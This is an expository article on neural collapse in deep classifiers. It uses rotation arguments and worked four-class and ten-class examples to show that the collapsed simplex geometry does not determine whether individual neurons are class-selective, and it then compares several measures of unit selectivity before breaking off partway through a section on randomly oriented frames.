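# Why neural collapse geometry does not single out class-selective neurons

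## Neural collapse, single units and directions

Neural collapse is a pattern in the last layer of neural networks that sort inputs into classes. It tends to appear when training continues after the network has stopped making mistakes on its training examples. The representations of examples in each class draw together until they nearly coincide. The points where they gather, one per class, spread out until they are all equally far apart. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described and named the pattern in *Prevalence of neural collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, and split it into four properties.

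Other researchers study neural networks one neuron at a time, and their classic finding is a neuron that responds to one recognisable thing. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how people inspecting text-processing networks by hand found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. In an image classifier, the counterpart would be a neuron that responds to one class, such as cats. A network that maps all cat images to one point seems like it should contain such a neuron, and checking this requires exact definitions of neural collapse and class-selective neurons.

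### A classifier and its class means

A deep classifier has two parts. The first part has many layers and turns an input x, such as an image, into a list of p numbers, h(x), called the last-layer features. Each number is the activation of one unit, or neuron, for that input. We can treat h(x) as a point in a space with p axes, one per unit.

The second part is linear. For K classes it consists of a K-by-p matrix of weights W and a list of K biases b, and it gives each class a score:

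score of class k = w_k · h(x) + b_k

Here w_k is row k of W, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Since w_k has an entry for every unit, the score of "cat" can depend on the whole layer. Nothing in this set-up assigns units to classes, and the number of units p can be very different from the number of classes K. For example, in *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) trained networks with 4,096 units in the last hidden layer on datasets of 10 and of 100 classes.

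The theory mostly uses three vectors. The class mean μ_k is the average of h(x) over the training examples of class k. The global mean μ_G is the average over all training examples, which in a balanced dataset (equally many examples per class) is also the average of the class means. The centred class mean is μ_k − μ_G. Papyan and colleagues mostly write "class means" for the centred ones, which is harmless in their paper but can mislead elsewhere. In the many networks whose first part ends with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, only the centred class means have negative entries.

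Two matrices describe the spread of the features. The within-class covariance Σ_W averages (h − μ_k)(h − μ_k)ᵀ over all examples and measures how far examples lie from their own class mean. The between-class covariance Σ_B averages (μ_k − μ_G)(μ_k − μ_G)ᵀ over the classes and measures how far the class means lie from the centre.

### The four properties

Papyan and colleagues state neural collapse as four limits that a network approaches as training proceeds.

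- NC1, variability collapse: Σ_W → 0. Every example of a class ends up at the class mean.
- NC2, convergence to a simplex equiangular tight frame (simplex ETF): the centred class means approach equal length, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches −1/(K−1).
- NC3, self-duality: the rows of W line up with the centred class means. If Ṁ is the p-by-K matrix with the centred class means as its columns, then ‖Wᵀ/‖W‖ − Ṁ/‖Ṁ‖‖ → 0, where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries.
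- NC4, nearest class mean: the class with the highest score w_k · h + b_k becomes the class whose mean μ_k lies closest to h.

The cosine in NC2 follows from centring the class means. In a balanced dataset, the K centred class means sum to zero. If they all have length r and every pair has the same cosine c, the squared length of their sum is Kr² + K(K−1)cr². This must be zero, so c = −1/(K−1). No K vectors of equal length can have all their pairwise cosines below this value, so the class means are as far apart in angle as K vectors can be.

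The four properties hang together. Papyan and colleagues prove that if NC1 and NC2 hold exactly, and if the linear part is the best possible one for those features under squared-error loss, then NC3 and NC4 hold too. (They prove a parallel result for the classifier with the widest margin, which is the relevant one for the more common cross-entropy loss.) The last step of the proof is short. Once W is proportional to the centred class means, the class with the highest score is the one with the largest value of (μ_k − μ_G) · (h − μ_G). The squared distance from h to a class mean expands into

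‖h − μ_k‖² = ‖h − μ_G‖² − 2(μ_k − μ_G) · (h − μ_G) + ‖μ_k − μ_G‖²

The first term is the same for every class. So is the third, because NC2 makes the class means equal in length. Only the middle term varies, so the class with the highest score is the one with the nearest mean.

Real networks approach these limits without reaching them. Researchers measure the remaining gap for each property with a quantity that should fall to zero, and *Neural Collapse* (Kothapalli, 2022), a review of the field, collects the usual ones. For NC1, the quantity is the trace of Σ_W Σ_B⁺ divided by K, where Σ_B⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Σ_B. This is roughly the within-class spread as a fraction of the between-class spread. For NC4, it is the share of examples on which the network and the nearest-mean rule disagree.

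Deciding whether a network has collapsed takes judgement. In *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out that under realistic training the collapse measures level off at small values above zero, so there is no rigorous criterion for distinguishing a collapsed network from one that has only moved towards collapse. Across some 3,900 training runs, they also found that the result depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. A small convolutional network trained on pictures of clothing reached 0.05 on NC1 and 0.29 on NC2 with plain stochastic gradient descent. With AdamW, a very common alternative, it stopped at 0.20 and 0.54, and they conclude that AdamW does not produce collapse.

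Other networks remain far from collapse. In *The Sign Code* (2026), most of the feedforward networks still had more scatter within classes than between them after 80 epochs (passes through the training data) on photographs of house numbers. The theoretical case for collapse is stronger. In *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) prove that the best attainable solutions for two standard families of deep network are approximately collapsed, and that they get closer to collapse as the network gets deeper. In practice, a "collapsed network" is one that has come close to the four limits.

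### The simplex equiangular tight frame

For two classes, the shape in NC2 is a pair of opposite arrows. For three, it is three arrows from the centre of an equilateral triangle to its corners, 120 degrees apart. For four, the arrows run from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its corners. As the number of classes grows, the angle between any two arrows shrinks towards 90 degrees. It is about 96 degrees for ten classes and barely over 90 for a thousand.

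Papyan and colleagues define the frame in two steps. The standard simplex ETF is the set of columns of the K-by-K matrix

M⋆ = √(K/(K−1)) · (I − J/K)

where I is the identity matrix and J is the matrix with a one in every position. For three classes the columns come out as roughly (0.82, −0.41, −0.41), (−0.41, 0.82, −0.41) and (−0.41, −0.41, 0.82). Each has length 1, and each pair has cosine −1/2, as it should.

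Read those columns as the centred class means of a layer with three units, and the layer has one unit per class: unit 1 is high for class 1 and low for the other two, and so on down the line. Anyone who meets neural collapse through this matrix could be forgiven for taking that to be part of the finding. But the standard matrix is only the first step. Papyan and colleagues go on to say that "we allow other poses, as well as rescaling", and define the general simplex ETF as the columns of

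M = αUM⋆

where α is a positive scale factor and U is a p-by-K partial orthogonal matrix, meaning that UᵀU = I (this requires p to be at least K). The matrix U does two jobs. It carries the frame from K dimensions into the p-dimensional space of the layer, and it settles how the frame lies relative to the unit axes there, which is the frame's orientation. Any U with UᵀU = I will do, since none of them alters a length or an angle, and NC2 concerns only lengths and angles.

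The same freedom appears in their explanation of why this shape should arise. They consider how to place K code words, none longer than 1, so that a linear decoder makes as few mistakes as possible under slight random noise. They prove that the best arrangement is the standard simplex ETF "or a rotation of it". Later papers keep this convention. Súkeník and colleagues call the standard matrix, up to scale, the "un-rotated ETF", and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) uses no standard matrix and defines the frame by its inner products, as K vectors in K − 1 dimensions. That definition allows a slightly smaller layer. Three classes need only a plane, so a layer with two units can hold them. In general, as *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) states, the number of classes may exceed the number of feature dimensions by at most one.

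### What the 2020 study measured

The evidence that started the field came from Papyan and colleagues, who trained three families of convolutional network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven standard image datasets (MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR10, CIFAR100, STL10 and ImageNet). They trained each pairing of network family and dataset at 25 learning rates, or 10 for ImageNet, for a total of 480 models. For each pairing they kept the model with the lowest test error at the end of training, so the published curves follow 21 networks. All the models trained on balanced data with cross-entropy loss and stochastic gradient descent for 300 or 350 epochs, well past the point where training error reaches zero.

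At intervals during training they passed the training images through the network and computed means and covariances of the last-layer features. From these they tracked six things:

- how much the lengths of the centred class means vary, relative to their average
- how much the cosines vary from one pair of classes to another
- how far the cosines lie, on average, from −1/(K−1)
- the distance between W and the matrix of centred class means, after rescaling both
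- the within-class spread relative to the between-class spread
- the share of test images on which the network and the nearest-mean rule disagree

They also tracked the first three measures for the rows of W. The measures fell during training and kept falling after the network had stopped making training errors. This is solid evidence of collapse in image classifiers trained this way.

Everything on the list is a length, an angle, a variance or a count of decisions. The list doesn't include the activation of a single unit, and the study did not set out to examine one. Papyan and colleagues name "better interpretability" among the benefits of collapse, but they support this with a simple geometry and a simple decision rule for the layer as a whole.

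Their best-known figure can mislead because its axes are not individual units. It uses real data from a VGG network trained on CIFAR10 to show the means of three randomly chosen classes moving to the corners of a triangle as training proceeds. A footnote explains that they first rotated and rescaled the data to fit them into three dimensions, so a class mean that points straight up in the drawing does not correspond to any neuron.

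### Reading a unit and reading a direction

Imagine a layer with only two units. Plot the activation of unit 1 along the horizontal axis of a sheet of paper and the activation of unit 2 along the vertical axis, so that every image becomes a dot. Suppose that cats land at (2, 2), dogs at (2, −2) and trucks at (−2, 2). (These points are made up for simplicity and do not form a simplex ETF.)

Unit 1's value is how far right each dot lies. It is 2 for cats, 2 for dogs and −2 for trucks, so unit 1 does not separate cats from dogs. Unit 2 gives 2 for cats, −2 for dogs and 2 for trucks, so it does not separate cats from trucks. Measured along a line through the origin at 45 degrees, cats are at about 2.8, and dogs and trucks are both at 0. The signal for "cat" therefore lies along the diagonal between the two units' axes.

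A direction is any such line, given by a vector u of length 1, and reading it means computing u · h(x), a weighted sum of activations. A single unit is the special case in which u has a one in one position and zeros everywhere else. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes neurons in just this way, as the directions of the basis vectors of activation space, and warns that these may not be the directions that mean anything to a human observer. The classifier itself works by directions, since each score is a weighted sum over the whole layer. (Usage varies: *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) stretches the word "unit" to cover directions as well. The narrower sense, one unit for one coordinate, is the one that matters for cat neurons.)

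The property usually studied in single units is class selectivity, which Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, describe as how different a neuron's responses are across classes. A class-selective unit responds strongly to one class and weakly or not at all to the others. Testing for selectivity requires a numerical measure, and there are several competing ones. In a distributed code, by contrast, a pattern over many units marks the class and none of those units is selective for it, as in the example of the cats on the sheet of paper.

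Both arrangements come up in discussions of real networks. Barez and colleagues describe how early work looked for the function of individual neurons, and how much of the field turned from units to directions after later studies found that many neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. If NC1 to NC4 are all close to their limits in a trained network with K classes, it does not follow that the last layer contains a unit selective for each class, even though a collapsed last layer retains almost nothing about an input except its class.

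## The argument from rotation

The case against inferring class-selective units from neural collapse is a short piece of linear algebra:

1. NC2 fixes only the inner products between the centred class means, up to a common scale.
2. A rotation of activation space changes none of those inner products. NC1, NC3 and NC4 survive it as well, provided that the classifier's weights turn along with the features.
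3. The same rotation can turn a layer with one selective unit per class into a layer with no selective units.
4. A collapsed layer therefore need not contain selective units.

"Rotation" here includes reflections. It means any p-by-p matrix R with RᵀR = I.

Neuroscientists have a general version of this argument. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, describe a group of neurons by its tuning, which is how each neuron's response depends on the stimulus, and by its geometry, which is the set of distances between the response patterns that different stimuli evoke. Tuning determines geometry, but different tunings can produce the same geometry. In their example, each neuron responds most to edges at one particular angle and less as the edge tilts away from it. Shifting and rotating the set of response patterns produces neurons with very different tuning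 curves but exactly the same distances between patterns. So we cannot tell from the distances whether a few selective neurons carry a distinction or many neurons share it. A collapsed layer is an especially simple case, with only K patterns, all equally far apart.

### What NC2 fixes

Write m_k for the centred class mean μ_k − μ_G, and choose the scale so that each m_k has length 1. At full collapse, NC2 then amounts to one table of numbers:

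m_j · m_k = 1 if j = k, and −1/(K−1) otherwise

Lengths and angles both come from inner products, so NC2 depends only on this table. Each entry is the sum, over all units, of the product of the two classes' values at that unit. NC2 constrains these sums, which don't determine how much each unit contributes.

*Imitate Optimal Policy* (2025), a paper on collapse in reinforcement learning, allows layers with as few as K − 1 units. The table also covers layers of this size, which have too few units for the K perpendicular columns of U.

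According to *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026), NC1 to NC3, which make up most of neural collapse, depend on the features of labelled examples only through the inner products between those features. For NC3, this requires the classifier W to be the one that ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) would fit to the layer's features. If you rotate the features and refit, ridge regression returns the old weights, rotated to match.

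Researchers often use a table of this kind to compare the representations of two networks because rotation does not affect it. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) describes rotation-invariance as a reasonable property to want in such a summary. It is reasonable for comparing populations of neurons, but a rotation-invariant summary contains no information about individual units.

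### The four properties under a rotation

Suppose a layer, collapsed or not, has features h, classifier weights W and biases b. If we replace every h by Rh and W by WRᵀ, and leave b unchanged, each class mean μ_k becomes Rμ_k, the global mean μ_G becomes Rμ_G, and the matrix Ṁ of centred class means becomes RṀ.

- NC1: the within-class covariance becomes RΣ_WRᵀ, which is zero exactly when Σ_W is zero.
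- NC2: the table of inner products becomes (RṀ)ᵀ(RṀ) = ṀᵀRᵀRṀ = ṀᵀṀ, the same table as before.
- NC3: the difference between the rescaled classifier and the rescaled means becomes R(Wᵀ/‖W‖ − Ṁ/‖Ṁ‖), and multiplying by R does not change a Frobenius norm.
- NC4: the scores are WRᵀRh + b = Wh + b, and the distances are ‖Rh − Rμ_k‖ = ‖h − μ_k‖, so neither the network's choice nor the nearest class mean changes for any input.

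None of these lines assumes that the layer has reached the limit. The rotation also leaves the usual measure of NC1 unchanged, because that measure is a trace and the two copies of R cancel inside it. The same is true of all six quantities that Papyan and colleagues tracked, so their measurements could not have distinguished a layer from its rotated copy. The two layers also give the same class scores on every input, including inputs outside the training set.

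The classifier must rotate with the features. If R = −I, every activation changes sign. If W stays the same and the biases are equal, the network then ranks the classes in reverse order.

The earlier layers of a real network might not be able to produce the rotated features, since a ReLU, for example, cannot output negative numbers. This does not affect the argument, because NC1 to NC4 place no condition on how the features are produced.

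### Four classes in two orientations

A unit's *class response* is the list of its K values in the centred class means. Each value is the unit's average activation for one class minus its average over all classes, so a negative value means that the unit's average activation for that class is below its overall average. Neural collapse also does not fix this overall average. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* that adding the same vector to every feature changes none of the network's scores if the biases compensate for it.

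Suppose a network has four classes (cat, dog, car and truck) and a layer of four units. The table shows two possible sets of class responses. The upper half is the standard simplex ETF, and the lower half comes from a Hadamard matrix, a square array of +1s and −1s whose rows are perpendicular to one another.

| Orientation | Unit | Cat | Dog | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 0.866 | −0.289 | −0.289 | −0.289 |
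| Standard | 2 | −0.289 | 0.866 | −0.289 | −0.289 |
| Standard | 3 | −0.289 | −0.289 | 0.866 | −0.289 |
| Standard | 4 | −0.289 | −0.289 | −0.289 | 0.866 |
| Hadamard | 1 | 0.577 | 0.577 | −0.577 | −0.577 |
| Hadamard | 2 | 0.577 | −0.577 | 0.577 | −0.577 |
| Hadamard | 3 | 0.577 | −0.577 | −0.577 | 0.577 |
| Hadamard | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each column is one centred class mean. In the standard orientation, the squared entries of a column are 3/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/12, which add up to 1. The inner product of two different columns has two terms of −1/4 (0.866 × −0.289) and two terms of 1/12 ((−0.289)²), which add up to −1/3.

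In the Hadamard orientation, the three squared entries in each column are all 1/3, so they again add up to 1. Any two classes have the same sign on one unit and opposite signs on the other two, so their inner product is 1/3 − 1/3 − 1/3 = −1/3. Both halves of the table therefore satisfy NC2 exactly for K = 4.

A rotation connects them. Each new unit is half of a sum and difference of the old ones:

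- new unit 1 = ½ (unit 1 + unit 2 − unit 3 − unit 4)
- new unit 2 = ½ (unit 1 − unit 2 + unit 3 − unit 4)
- new unit 3 = ½ (unit 1 − unit 2 − unit 3 + unit 4)
- new unit 4 = ½ (unit 1 + unit 2 + unit 3 + unit 4)

The four rows of coefficients each have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so they form a rotation matrix. For cats, the value of new unit 1 is ½ (0.866 − 0.289 + 0.289 + 0.289) = 0.577, as in the table.

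One simple measure of selectivity is the gap between a unit's highest and second-highest class responses. This gap is 1.155 for every unit in the standard orientation. It is zero for every unit in the Hadamard orientation, because two classes tie for first place on each of the first three units and all four tie on the last. An investigator looking for a cat neuron would find one in the standard layer, but the Hadamard layer would have only three units that respond equally to cats and one other class, and a fourth that does not respond to cats.

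The first Hadamard unit is high for cats and dogs and low for cars and trucks. The second unit groups cats with cars, and the third groups cats with trucks. These three groupings are equivalent in the geometry, so the geometry is no basis for singling out the first unit as an "animal neuron".

A similar example works for ten classes, which can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways. Each division gets its own unit, with a value of 1/√126 (about 0.089) for classes in one group and −1/√126 for classes in the other. Any remaining units are silent. Each class mean then has length 1. Two given classes fall into the same group in 56 of the divisions and into different groups in 70, so their inner product is (56 − 70)/126 = −1/9, as NC2 requires for K = 10. Every active unit responds equally to five classes. The arrangement fits in a layer of 512 units, which, according to Zhu and colleagues,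 is the typical size for a ResNet on the ten-class dataset CIFAR10.

### How many orientations there are

Rotations are also the only way in which two simplex ETFs of the same scale can differ. Let A and B be two p-by-K matrices whose columns have the same inner products, so that AᵀA = BᵀB. Take any list x of K coefficients and use it to mix the columns of each matrix. The two mixtures have the same length:

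‖Ax‖² = xᵀAᵀAx = xᵀBᵀBx = ‖Bx‖²

So the rule "send Ax to Bx" preserves lengths. It is also consistent, because if Ax = Ay for two lists x and y, then A(x − y) has length zero, so B(x − y) does too, and Bx = By. The rule therefore defines a rotation from the space that A's columns span to the space that B's columns span. The same number of perpendicular directions remain outside each span, and pairing them off in any way extends the rule to a rotation R of the whole space, with RA = B.

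Reordering the classes is a kind of rotation. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon*, distinguish two kinds of equivalence between frames. One frame may be a rotated copy of the other, or it may contain the same vectors in a different order. Reordering the vectors of a simplex ETF leaves the table of inner products unchanged because all the off-diagonal entries are equal, so some rotation must have the same effect as the reordering. The geometry therefore gives no reason to group cats with dogs rather than with trucks.

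Standard tools for comparing networks inherit this blindness to orientation. One of them, the Procrustes distance, measures how far apart two sets of responses remain after the best possible rotation. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, explain that it is zero exactly when one set is a shifted, rescaled, rotated or reflected copy of the other. Any two perfectly collapsed layers of the same size that sort the same balanced dataset into the same classes are therefore at Procrustes distance zero. Khosla and Williams also describe a stricter measure, the one-to-one matching distance, which allows a reordering of the units but no other rotation. For the two four-class layers in the table, the Procrustes distance is 0 and the one-to-one matching distance works out at 1. (On that scale, two layers whose units are entirely uncorrelated with each other would be about 1.41 apart.)

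It is also possible to count how much freedom the orientation has. The K centred class means sum to zero, so the first K − 1 of them determine the last. Those K − 1 vectors contain p(K−1) numbers. With the overall scale held fixed, NC2 imposes K − 1 conditions on their lengths and (K−1)(K−2)/2 on their inner products, which makes K(K−1)/2 conditions in total. The number of free parameters is therefore

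p(K−1) − K(K−1)/2

For three classes and two units, the formula gives 4 − 3 = 1. This one free parameter is the angle by which an equilateral triangle can be rotated in the plane. For p = 512 and K = 10, the formula gives 4,608 − 45 = 4,563, so NC2 fixes about one percent of the degrees of freedom in the class means, and the other 99 percent are orientation. The free share is smaller when there are many classes. With the 2,048 features that Zhu and colleagues give for a ResNet on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, about three quarters of the roughly two million degrees of freedom remain free.

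These counts do not give the probability of finding selective units. A random orientation would almost never exactly match one of the finitely many placements of the standard matrix on ten of the 512 units, but orientations close to those placements would also have strongly selective units. Nothing so far implies that training produces a random orientation, either.

### Any class response is possible for a unit

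The four-class example shows two kinds of unit. More generally, for any K numbers that sum to zero and are not all zero, some orientation of the simplex ETF gives a unit whose class response is proportional to those numbers. The numbers must sum to zero because the centred class means do.

The proof takes a few lines. Call the numbers a_1 to a_K, and use them to combine the centred class means into one vector:

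v = a_1 m_1 + a_2 m_2 + … + a_K m_K

Now take the inner product of v with the mean of class j. The term for class j itself contributes a_j. Each of the other terms contributes its own coefficient times −1/(K−1), and the other coefficients add up to −a_j. So

m_j · v = a_j + a_j/(K−1) = (K/(K−1)) a_j

Projecting the class means onto v therefore gives the chosen numbers, all multiplied by the same constant. Since the numbers are not all zero, v is nonzero, and some rotation carries its direction onto the axis of unit 1. After that rotation, reading unit 1 gives the same values as projecting onto v did before, so unit 1 has the chosen class response.

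If the class means have length 1, the actual values are the chosen numbers multiplied by √(K/(K−1)) and divided by the length of the list (a_1, …, a_K). For four classes, this produces units such as these:

| Chosen numbers | Cat | Dog | Car | Truck | What the unit would look like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, −1, −1, −1 | 1 | −0.333 | −0.333 | −0.333 | a cat neuron |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0.577 | 0.577 | −0.577 | −0.577 | an animal neuron |
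| 1, −1, 0, 0 | 0.816 | −0.816 | 0 | 0 | cats against dogs, with no response to vehicles |
| 4, 1, −2, −3 | 0.843 | 0.211 | −0.422 | −0.632 | nothing with an obvious name |

All four units could occur in layers with exactly the same collapsed geometry. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) expresses a similar idea informally: if representations are rotation-invariant, a single neuron could represent any feature while the network's outputs stay the same. In a fully collapsed last layer, these features can only be patterns over the K classes, because the layer retains nothing else about the input.

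The argument about selectivity needs at least three classes, because the result is nearly trivial with two. A unit's two centred class means sum to zero, so they are a and −a, and every unit that varies between the classes is higher for one and lower for the other. Rotation can only change how much each unit varies and which class it is higher for.

The result also applies to only one unit at a time, because all the units share a fixed set of class means. Suppose that unit 1 is the cat neuron in the first row of the table, with a value of 1 for cats. The mean for cats has length 1, so every other unit must be at exactly its own average when the network sees a cat. No other unit can then have a value of 1 for dogs, because the mean for dogs also has length 1 and already has a value of −0.333 at unit 1. This is why the standard orientation, which treats all the classes equally, gives each class's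 own unit a value of 0.866 rather than 1.

### What the geometry does fix

In a collapsed layer with K classes, the mean activation of at least K − 1 units must vary across classes.

Suppose that only q units vary between classes. Every centred class mean is then zero at every other unit, so the centred class means all lie in a q-dimensional space. They span K − 1 dimensions, because the proof above showed that combining them with coefficients that sum to zero gives the zero vector only if every coefficient is zero, and there are K − 1 independent ways to choose coefficients that sum to zero. So q is at least K − 1. At least nine of the 512 units must vary between classes on CIFAR10, and at least 999 of the 2,048 on ImageNet.

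Squared class responses give the same minimum number of active units and also show how the total response can be divided among units. If each class mean has length 1, the squares of all the class responses in the layer add up to K. Any one unit can contribute at most K/(K−1), which it does when its axis lies within the space spanned by the class means, so at least K−1 units must be active. In the four-class example, the total is 4 and the ceiling is 4/3. The Hadamard orientation has three units at the ceiling and a fourth at zero, while the standard orientation has four units that contribute 1 each. A wider layer could divide the total among more units, as in the ten-class arrangement with 126 active units, up to every unit in the layer.

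The minimum limits how few units can carry the classes, but it does not require any of them to be selective. A layer that uses only K − 1 units has one too few to give each class its own unit.

### Two misreadings

Some papers write the simplex ETF in a way that suggests trained networks have one unit per class. For example, *Leveraging Intermediate Neural Collapse with Simplex ETFs for Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2024) correctly lists the NC2 conditions in terms of lengths and angles, but its formula for the resulting frame uses the first columns of an identity matrix where Papyan and colleagues have the free matrix U. Taken literally, this formula gives each class its own unit and leaves the remaining units inactive. This is a much stronger claim than the NC2 conditions support, since the Hadamard orientation also meets them.

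Zhu and colleagues chose to use the same identity-matrix formula. They wanted to fix the classifier's weights before training, so they had to pick an orientation. In the same paper, they describe the classifier that emerges from ordinary training as a simplex ETF "fully determined up to an arbitrary rotation". The standard matrix is convenient to write down because it starts from the identity matrix, which is also why its units are selective.

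It would be just as wrong to conclude that collapsed networks do *not* have selective units. Rotations work in both directions. The one that turns the standard layer into the Hadamard layer has an inverse, which turns three units without a favourite class and one silent unit into four selective units, and neural collapse survives that rotation equally well. Both of these statements are therefore false:

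- If a layer has collapsed, it has a selective unit for each class.
- If a layer has collapsed, it has no selective units.

The four-class table contains a counterexample to each of them, which is enough to refute both. Neural collapse is therefore logically independent of class selectivity, at least for three or more classes. This result can't be used to predict what an investigator will find in a particular network.

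Whether a rotation creates or destroys selective units also depends on how we measure selectivity. If we flip the sign of every unit in the standard orientation, unit 1 is at −0.866 for cats and 0.289 for every other class. Its selectivity is then zero when measured by the gap between the top two classes, but it still distinguishes cats perfectly because its value is lower for cats than for any other class.

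The unit axes may still be meaningful in practice. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) warns that treating rotated representations as equivalent makes no sense when some dimensions already line up with meaningful axes. Its example is a set of word representations designed so that each axis runs between two opposites, such as "bright" and "dark". Rotating them would preserve every distance, but the axes would no longer correspond to those opposites. There is evidence that ordinary networks also favor particular axes to some degree. Khosla and Williams report that the tuning of individual units in deep layers recurs across networks more often than chance would predict, which would be surprising if each network's orientation were random.

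Inferring selective units from neural collapse therefore requires a further premise about the units themselves, such as a constraint on the sign of each activation or a training rule that treats the unit axes differently from other directions. Such premises seem worth looking for because many units in the collapsed ReLU networks of Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto are silent for some classes and active for others.

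## Measuring whether one unit is selective for a class

A unit that is active for some classes and silent for others might still be poor at detecting cats. Researchers use numerical measures of selectivity, but these can give very different results for the same unit. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) compared several of them on AlexNet, an early image classifier with 1,000 classes. One unit looks like a monarch butterfly detector when judged by the 60 images that activated it most strongly, because 59 of them showed monarchs. But those 59 were only 5 percent of the 1,241 monarch images, and another 72 monarch images did not activate the unit at all.

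### Comparing class means

The most common measure comes from neuroscience. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted it to classes and called it the selectivity index:

selectivity index = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class where that mean is highest, and μ_rest is its mean activation across all the other classes. The index is 0 if the unit's mean is the same for every class and 1 if the unit is active for only one class. A unit that averages 6 for cats and 2 for the other classes has an index of 4/8 = 0.5.

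The formula requires activations that are never negative, as in the ReLU networks that Morcos and colleagues studied. With negative values, the denominator can shrink to zero or change sign. If the class means are centred, a unit's K class responses sum to zero, so the average of the other responses is −1/(K−1) times the highest. The index is then K/(K−2) for every unit that varies between classes. For four classes, it is 2 for both the cat neuron in the standard orientation and the Hadamard units, which have no single preferred class.

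The index therefore has to use the raw activations, including the unit's overall average, which neural collapse does not constrain. If we add 10 to every activation of the unit in the example, its means become 16 and 12 and its index falls from 0.5 to 0.14.

One way to handle negative activations is to take absolute values first. *Towards Interpretable Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation* (You, Tsai and colleagues, 2021) did this for networks that estimate how far away each part of a scene is, using ranges of distance in place of classes. The index then stays between 0 and 1, but it treats a strongly negative response like a strongly positive one.

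### Counting the examples that activate a unit

Class consistency uses counts instead of averages. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the share of the examples that activate a unit that belong to the most common class among them. *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) applied the same measure to ordinary supervised classifiers.

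Measuring consistency also requires non-negative activations, or at least a value that means "off". If a unit's activations are never exactly zero, every example counts as activating it, and with balanced classes its consistency is 1/K whatever it responds to. In a fully collapsed ReLU layer, either all of a class's examples activate a unit or none do, so the unit's consistency is 1 divided by the number of classes that activate it.

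Class consistency does not depend on how strong the activations are. If a unit's activation is 10 for cats and 0.1 for each of nine other classes, its selectivity index is 0.98, but its class consistency is only 0.1. Both measures also reach their maximum for a unit that responds to a single cat image and to nothing else, because neither depends on how many cat images the unit misses.

### Drawing a threshold

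Gale and colleagues recommend treating the unit as a detector. Choose a class and a threshold, and call an image a cat if the unit's activation is above the threshold. Recall is the share of cats above it, and specificity is the share of other images below it. A combined score is

informedness = recall + specificity − 1

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Maximum informedness is the best score over all classes and thresholds. It depends only on the order of the activations, so it works with negative values, and adding a constant to the unit has no effect.

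A high score can still go with many false alarms when the class is rare. The butterfly unit's maximum informedness was 0.82, but more than 99 percent of the images above its best threshold were not monarchs. (The whole set contained 721,536 images, so even a small error rate on the others produces far more images than there are monarchs.)

Maximum informedness is too lenient a measure in a perfectly collapsed layer. Each unit has the same value for every example of a class, so if one class alone has the highest value, a threshold just below that value separates it from the others without error. The unit then has a maximum informedness of 1, even if the next class's value is only slightly lower. The Hadamard units with tied classes score 2/3.

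### How many units a class direction uses

Selectivity can also be approached from the side of the class. Take the centred class mean for cats and scale it to length 1. Call the result u, the class direction. Its participation ratio is

P = 1 / (u_1⁴ + u_2⁴ + … + u_p⁴)

*Sparse chaos in cortical circuits* (2024) uses this quantity to estimate how many neurons contribute to a direction in a simulated brain circuit. If one unit carries the whole direction, P is 1. If all p units contribute equally, each u_i² is 1/p and P is p. P does not depend on the signs of the entries, so it can also be used when activations are negative.

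For ten classes in the standard orientation, the participation ratio P is 1.23, slightly above 1 because centring leaves a small negative entry at each of the other nine units. In the arrangement with 126 units that each split the classes five against five, P is 126. A low P shows that few units carry a class, but those units could also respond to other classes.

| Measure | Unit active for one class only | Unit with a slight preference, full collapse | Needs non-negative activations? |
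|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity index | 1 | depends on the unit's overall average | yes |
| Class consistency | 1 | 1 / number of active classes | yes |
| Maximum informedness | 1 | 1 | no |

### What a random orientation gives

NC2 allows any orientation, so a natural baseline is how selective single units would be in a layer whose orientation is picked at random, with every rotation equally likely.

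In the formula M = αUM⋆, each unit corresponds to one row of U, which contains K numbers. When the orientation is random, these are K of the p coordinates of a random vector of length 1. Benigni, Coste and Dubach (2026), in *The delocalization of eigenvectors of real elliptic matrices*, recall a standard way to generate such a vector, which is to draw every coordinate independently from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) and then divide the vector by its length. With hundreds of units that length hardly varies, so the K numbers behave like independent Gaussian draws. Multiplying by M⋆ subtracts their average and rescales them slightly.

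A unit's class responses in a randomly oriented frame therefore look like K Gaussian draws with their mean removed. Every unit responds most strongly to some class by chance alone, because one of the K draws has to be the highest. On average, the highest of ten draws lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 lies 3.24 standard deviations above.

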